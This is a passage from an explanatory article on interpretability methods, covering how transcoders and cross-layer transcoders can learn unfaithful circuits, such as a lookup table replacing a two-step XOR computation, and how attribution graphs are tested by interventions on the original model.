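This feature activates on *p* and outputs *p*, which is the right answer because none of the numbers in *p* is negative. The original network does not treat *p* specially. The extra feature appears because the transcoder can handle *p* with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The three features that would normally handle *p* change direction so that they stay inactive on it.

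The output on *p* is the same either way, but a small change to the input reveals the difference. Suppose λ = 1, *b* = 2, and the ordinary features are inactive near *p*. On *p*, the first three numbers sum to 3, so the feature's strength is 1 and it outputs (1, 1, 1). If the third number drops to 0.8, the strength drops to 0.8 and the output becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The original network would output (1, 1, 0.8), because each of its outputs depends on only one input.

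Olah therefore proposes comparing the two networks' Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes with each input. Near *p*, the first three rows and columns are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding a penalty for the difference during training removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of compute in a large model, but comparing their effects on random directions gives the same penalty on average. Olah presents this as preliminary. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where each neuron can contribute to many features and some entries in the Jacobian are side effects of that overlap.

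Replacing one layer at a time limits how far the replacement's mechanism can diverge from the original model's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but requiring one to match another's memory after every step would probably force the two to be the same. A cross-layer transcoder loosens this constraint because its features can skip layers.

### Several steps rewritten as one

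*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer combines the two results. The second step is necessary, since blocking the first layer's results from reaching the second layer breaks the network.

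A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Four first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "yes", and wrote the final answer directly. Other first-layer features handled the "no" cases. The transcoder had replaced the model's two-step calculation with a lookup table, and no behavioural test on valid inputs could reveal this, because the model and the transcoder are both right on all 16. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps.

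The sparsity penalty encourages a single feature to write to several layers. Every active feature adds to the penalty, but having an already active feature write to more layers adds relatively little. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's output weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths for each layer. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, its combined length is therefore only twice what it would be for one layer.

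The evidence is weaker in language models because nobody knows the true steps. The researchers compared explanations of how Gemma-2 2B continues the text of a common software licence. Per-layer transcoders indicated that the model combines general features for lists of verbs with features specific to the licence, while cross-layer transcoders indicated almost pure memorisation. Increasing or decreasing the general verb features changed the model's output on both the real licence and an invented one, which favours the first account. But the model may also have memorised the answer, so the experiment does not settle which account is right.

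Ameisen and colleagues had already described a milder case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features, which hid this interaction. Merging shortens the explanation, and on a similar prompt it reduced the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. It is harmless if the later layers merely amplify an earlier result, but misleading if they transform that result into something new.

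### Testing attribution graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The errors appear as nodes with no inputs because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

Some scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. Completeness gives partial credit, measuring how much of each important node's input comes from something other than errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores describe only the substitute. The lookup table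 in the XOR network leaves no errors, so errors would not lower its scores.

A better check is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], explains that this test must use the original model because the graph comes from the replacement model, and an experiment there would agree with it by definition. *DifFRACT* ablated features in the original generator and compared the effects on 86 target features with the graph's predictions. It found the match comparable to earlier results for a language model, although the tests differed.

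In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for the last digit of the sum weakened, while those for its size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the model may have used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

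They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for identifying which features matter nearby, but much less reliable for tracing long chains of effects.

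Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their individual tests are coarse. They usually changed several features together, checked the direction of the effects, and chose the layers where the intervention worked best. To change an answer, they often had to push features to negative values rather than zero, which reverses a signal instead of removing it. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the tests cannot show why the model attends to a particular token. For instance, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows information coming from the correct option but not how the model identified that option as correct.

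Fixing attention also makes some tests almost certain to succeed. If the graph includes a direct connection from feature A to feature B, changing A nearly always changes B as predicted, because the connection is a linear effect calculated from the same weights. The informative test is whether B then affects a third feature or the answer as predicted.

These tests can also miss a step that the graph leaves out, because an experimenter who changes only the graph's features cannot directly change that step. In the XOR network, overwriting both layers' outputs with the transcoder's altered predictions would change the answer just as the lookup table predicts. Blocking the connection between the two layers of the original network would expose the error, because the lookup table implies that the second layer does not need the first layer's results.
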